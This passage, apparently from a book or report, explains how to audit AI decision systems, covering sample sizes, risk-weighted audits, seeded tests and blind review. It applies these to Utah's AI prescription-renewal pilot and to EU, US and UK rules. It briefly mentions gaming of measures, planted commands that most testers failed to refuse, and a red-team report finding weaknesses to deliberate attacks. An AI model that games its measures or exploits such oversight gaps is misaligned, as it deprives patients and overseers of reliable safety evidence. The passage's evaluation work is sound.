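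Bevan and Hamblin argue that people are unlikely to take a measure seriously if it gives them no reason to game it, so any system with real consequences needs defences against gaming from the start. That seems right, and for an AI decision system the most useful defence is an independent audit that covers the cases left out of the headline figure. If a tenth of those exclusions were wrong, a random sample of 30 would include at least one wrongly excluded case 96% of the time.

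Sometimes the organisation already has the evidence. The medical-device company had the full text of every query its employees sent, but headquarters read none of them and lowered the quota because branches complained about the workload. Reading a random sample of 300 would have shown that roughly a third were junk.

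## How much outcome review a safety claim needs

An organisation that wants to call its system safe has to check outcomes, which is slow and expensive. The number of cases it needs to check depends mainly on how rare failures are and how it chooses the cases.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system seriously harms people in a share *p* of cases, and a reviewer who never overlooks harm checks *n* cases chosen at random. The chance that all of them are clean is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the harm rate at which a clean review would be only 5% likely, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

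*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is approximately *−p*, so *p ≈ 3/n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so after 300 such cases it is about 1%.

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero. But a system that seriously harmed one patient in 150 would still have about a one-in-seven chance of showing no failures in 300 cases. If the review finds one failure, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and if it finds two, to about 6.3.

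For a claim about recall, *n* counts only dangerous cases. Showing that a system misses fewer than 5% of them takes about 60 dangerous cases with no misses. At 1% prevalence, a random sample would need about 6,000 cases to contain that many. A clinician has to establish the right answer for all 6,000, because checking only the flagged cases can't reveal a miss. At 15 minutes per case, that takes 1,500 hours.

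A test that allows no misses would also fail a good system, one with 99% recall, about 45% of the time. Using 124 dangerous cases and allowing up to two misses gives the same protection against a bad system, and the good one passes 87% of the time. The evaluator has to fix the number of cases and the pass mark in advance, or they could keep adding cases until the system passed.

### Auditing what the AI cleared

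Clinicians already see the requests that a renewal system flags, so an audit can concentrate on the ones it clears. In the example of 10,000 requests, the original AI cleared 9,861, of which 60 were dangerous. Suppose the service audits a random 2% of the cleared requests, or 197. Each dangerous request has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the audit would miss all 60 is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

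Nearly a third of such audits would therefore find nothing wrong with an AI that misses most of the dangerous requests. By the rule of three, a clean audit of 197 requests is compatible with about 150 dangerous renewals among those the AI cleared. The service would need to audit about 480 requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous request.

Risk-based sampling finds more problems for the same effort. Suppose the service uses simple rules, such as whether the patient takes a blood thinner or has just left hospital, to pick out 1,000 of the cleared requests, and these include 40 of the 60 dangerous requests. If it audits 100 of them and 100 of the other 8,861, it will find about four dangerous requests on average, and the chance of finding none falls to about 1%.

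The results then have to be weighted, because the audit over-represents risky requests. Each audited request in the high-risk group represents 10 requests, and each of the others represents about 89. If the audit finds four missed dangers in the high-risk group and none elsewhere, the weighted estimate is 40 missed dangers. Without weights, four in 200 audited requests would give an estimate of 197, more than three times the true number.

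Weighted estimates are right on average but can vary widely from one audit to the next. About one audit in five would find a danger in the low-risk group, and each danger found there adds 89 to the estimate. That group still needs sampling, because the rules for sorting requests reflect only the dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Seeded tests and blind second review

A seeded test plants known errors and measures how many of them reviewers catch, which an acceptance rate can't do. In one such test, only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the planted commands. A renewal service could invent a pregnant patient who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can harm a fetus, and show a physician an AI recommendation to renew the prescription. If physicians stopped 70 of 100 such renewals, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, give or take nine points.

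Staff have to write convincing cases, and the software has to stop any seeded prescription from reaching a pharmacy. Seeds may also make reviewers more alert, since adding 100 to the 10,000 real requests would roughly double the share that are dangerous. That could be good for patients, but the measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate reviewers achieve without seeds.

Testers can also test the AI itself on invented patients. Writing 60 dangerous cases costs much less than finding 60 among 6,000 real requests. However, the test covers only dangers the testers thought of, and invented patients may describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones do. The test also does not show how common such dangers are among real patients.

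In a blind second review, another clinician decides the case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first clinician's decision. This doubles the clinical work on each sampled case, and a third person may have to settle disagreements. But the second opinion isn't influenced by the first, and the overlap between the two gives an estimate of what both missed.

Suppose two clinicians separately read the 1,000 high-risk requests. The first finds 24 dangers and the second finds 20. The first clinician's 24 include 12 of the second's 20, or 60%. If she finds 60% of all the dangers, the total is 24 divided by 0.6, or 40. Together they find 32, so both miss about eight.

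This calculation assumes that one clinician's misses are unrelated to the other's. If neither physician has a blood test result, both will miss a failing kidney, and the estimate will be too low. Finding such cases requires information from outside the workflow, such as test results from a random sample of patients three months after renewal. That is the most expensive kind of review, and the patients who can't be reached may be the ones who fell ill.

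### The gates in Utah's agreement

Utah had to decide how much checking Doctronic's AI needed before it could renew prescriptions on its own. The company's proposal, attached to the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, relied on a study of 500 telehealth urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%.

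The two sides therefore differed on the diagnosis in about 95 cases but on the treatment in only four. This could happen because many minor illnesses get the same treatment, but it suggests that matching a treatment plan was an easy test. The study also concerned a different task, since urgent care rarely involves deciding whether a long-standing prescription has become dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that company scientists wrote the study and nobody reviewed it independently. It also quotes Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, who thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

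Schedule B of the agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Benchmarks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical completion |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

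Two published accounts of these gates differ from Schedule B. Medical Economics (2026) gave the first gate as 250 renewals for each class of drug, but Schedule B sets it at 250 patients across the whole pilot. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in phase two, but Schedule B requires a review of every decision. The office's director can amend the proposal in writing, so the rules in use may no longer match the signed text.

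Schedule B names the benchmarks but sets no pass mark for any of them, so a 70% agreement rate would satisfy the text as well as a 99% one. Officials will therefore choose the standard after seeing the results, while a company waits for their answer. The state can still stop a poor system, because it can cancel the pilot at any time.

If reviewers found no serious harm among the first 250 patients, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 1.2% by the rule of three, or 12 in 1,000. That is far too high for routine renewals. Finding none among another 1,000 patients from phase two would lower the bound to 0.24%, provided the AI stayed the same throughout and reviewers could see any harm.

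The gates provide even less evidence about recall. If 1% of requests are dangerous, 250 patients making one request each would make two or three dangerous requests, with an 8% chance of making none. All 1,250 patients would make about 12. An AI that caught all 12 could still be missing up to 22% of dangerous requests.

Patient harm in phase one is also a poor test of the AI, because a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The renewals that physicians object to, such as the 13 that both reviewers opposed on safety grounds, are better evidence of what might happen without physician review.

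### Reading the 91% and the 97%

In the first five months, the AI proposed a renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these proposals agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, TechTarget reports, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the proposed renewals.

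The second physician re-examined only disagreements, so that review could raise the figure but not lower it, as with any panel that works this way. Suppose a second physician had reviewed every proposed renewal and had also wanted more information in 9% of them. Both would have objected to 3%, so at least one would have objected to 15%, and both would have approved 85%.

Neither figure is wrong, and physicians disagree with one another about renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says Doctronic's physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a real achievement if it holds up, though the physicians judged only from the information the AI had gathered.

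The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians thought 31% of those referrals were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI approved all the cases that physicians thought it was too cautious to approve, it would propose renewals in about 81% of cases instead of 72%.

That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but it would also weaken the earlier evidence. The rule of three applies to one system, and a retuned AI that approves more requests is a different one. Its newly approved cases are also the ones closest to the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. The state could require a fresh count after any such change, or at least a full review of the kinds of request that the old version would have passed on. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford,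 has warned more generally that once a tool is in use, its vendor may be able to make significant changes without the original scrutiny.

### The outcomes Utah tracks

At the launch, state officials said they would track whether patients got refills on time and took their medicine, as well as access, satisfaction, safety, workflow and cost. Schedule B's benchmarks cover only part of that list, and none directly measures a patient's health. Phase three includes an annual review that covers clinical outcomes.

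The agreement also requires monthly reports from the start, covering how many renewals the AI approved and refused, how often physicians agreed with each type of decision, and users' complaints. Doctronic must report any adverse health outcome it "becomes aware" of, but the agreement doesn't require it to contact patients to look for them. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the pilot.

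About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received two monthly reports. The office and the company had agreed to start with core safety measures and add economic and public-health outcomes later. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Starting with safety makes sense, but the safety measures in phase one are mostly physicians' opinions of the AI's decisions. Safety also depends on whether the patients stayed well, which gets harder to find out the longer the state waits to ask them.

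Some of the changes the state proposed in May could produce better evidence. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended a first supply of only 30 days, then a visit with a physician at about day 90 that includes a check of kidney function. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test on file and a similar visit. These changes are meant to protect patients, but the visits would also show what had happened to some of those at highest risk. The state would need to count the patients who never came back and compare groups at the same length of time after renewal.

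### The board and the state

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it was live. In a letter of 20 April, 11 members argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment of side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for years. The members recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending further discussion.

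The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. It said that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and prompted many changes, and that phase two would begin only after phase one had shown consistent safety. It also invited the board to review the data, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics".

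Other facts favour the state. It knew of no serious incident by the three-month update. It has since started an independent evaluation and removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also commissioned or received a third-party red-teaming report, for which testers tried to make the system misbehave. They found possible weaknesses to deliberate attacks, but the state thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

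The state was probably right not to suspend phase one. Physician review makes it much safer than what comes later, and suspending it would have stopped the collection of evidence. But officials went too far in writing that this review ensured the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". Physicians can approve dangerous recommendations, and nobody has published a test that plants such recommendations to measure how many these physicians catch.

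The board's objections matter more for the move to phase two. Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. He gave the example of someone on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer. A structured question about bleeding might reveal the problem if the patient notices the symptoms and answers honestly.

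In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the board that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe". It opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors or works less well for underserved groups. Supporters of medical AI point out that doctors have an economic interest in keeping this work, but that doesn't make the request for evidence unreasonable.

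### Where the pilot stands

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The 12-month agreement took effect on 24 October 2025, more than two months before the service opened. The state could extend it once, by up to 12 months, if Doctronic asked at least 30 days before it ended. Whether the state extended it is unclear.

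Utah has widened the experiment, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the first of three new pilots, in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams and gels to new patients. Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI issues them. For the next 500 patients, they review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

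One hundred cases without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at only 3%. But the service excludes oral drugs and severe acne, so a mistake should usually do much less harm than one with a blood thinner, which makes a smaller first gate defensible. The company's evidence is another agreement rate, as it says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. More encouragingly, Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the October launch also brought in outside evaluators.

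Waiting for Doctronic to complete enough ordinary renewals would take too long. To show that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm, Utah would have to follow up 3,000 renewals and find no serious harm in any of them. The AI completed fewer than 600 from January through September, so at that pace reaching 3,000 would take nearly four years.

Comparing the AI directly with ordinary human renewals, which the state considers the fair standard, would require even more patients. If human renewals seriously harmed 0.5% of patients, a study would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the AI doubled the rate.

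Utah could learn more from a few hundred well-chosen cases. Before phase two, it could run at least 60 invented patients through the AI for each main kind of danger, and mix some of the same cases into the physicians' queue. Physicians from outside the company could do a blind review of a risk-weighted sample of real renewals, using full health records. The state could publish the pass marks before testing starts. These checks would reveal poor recall within weeks, but they would not prove that serious harm is rarer than one in 1,000.

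### What the law requires

A similar service in the European Union would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. That category covers AI in medical devices that need outside certification, as well as uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. Unlike Utah's agreement, the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance.

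The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. Providers can largely choose the metrics themselves. A provider could state an average accuracy of 98.41%, but the instructions must also describe known risks and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups.

The Act requires providers to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Awareness of the bias is a modest safeguard, since doctors trained in AI often followed bad advice in the Pakistani trial. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras, the Act also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. That is close to a second review, but it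 isn't blind, because both people know which match the system proposed.

After the sale, providers must actively collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 if someone has died. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Outcomes such as loan defaults or slow kidney damage may take longer than that to appear, so a careful organisation would keep the logs longer.

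These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The United States has no equivalent general law. A White House budget office memorandum from April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for their own high-impact AI, including testing before use, continuing monitoring and human oversight. Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply, unless they get a waiver. The memorandum doesn't apply to private companies such as Doctronic.

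The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued draft guidance in January 2025 that encourages makers of AI devices to plan how they will monitor performance after sale. That September it asked the public how best to measure performance in real use, including how to detect gradual deterioration. The agency told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought permission. Utah can't settle the matter itself because a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, as Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out.

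Britain tightened its rules for medical devices, including software, in June 2025. Manufacturers must now run a system for monitoring devices in use, and they generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, down from 30. Faster reporting helps when someone recognises the harm and connects it with the software. Neither these rules nor the EU's specify how many apparently successful cases a company must check for unreported harm.
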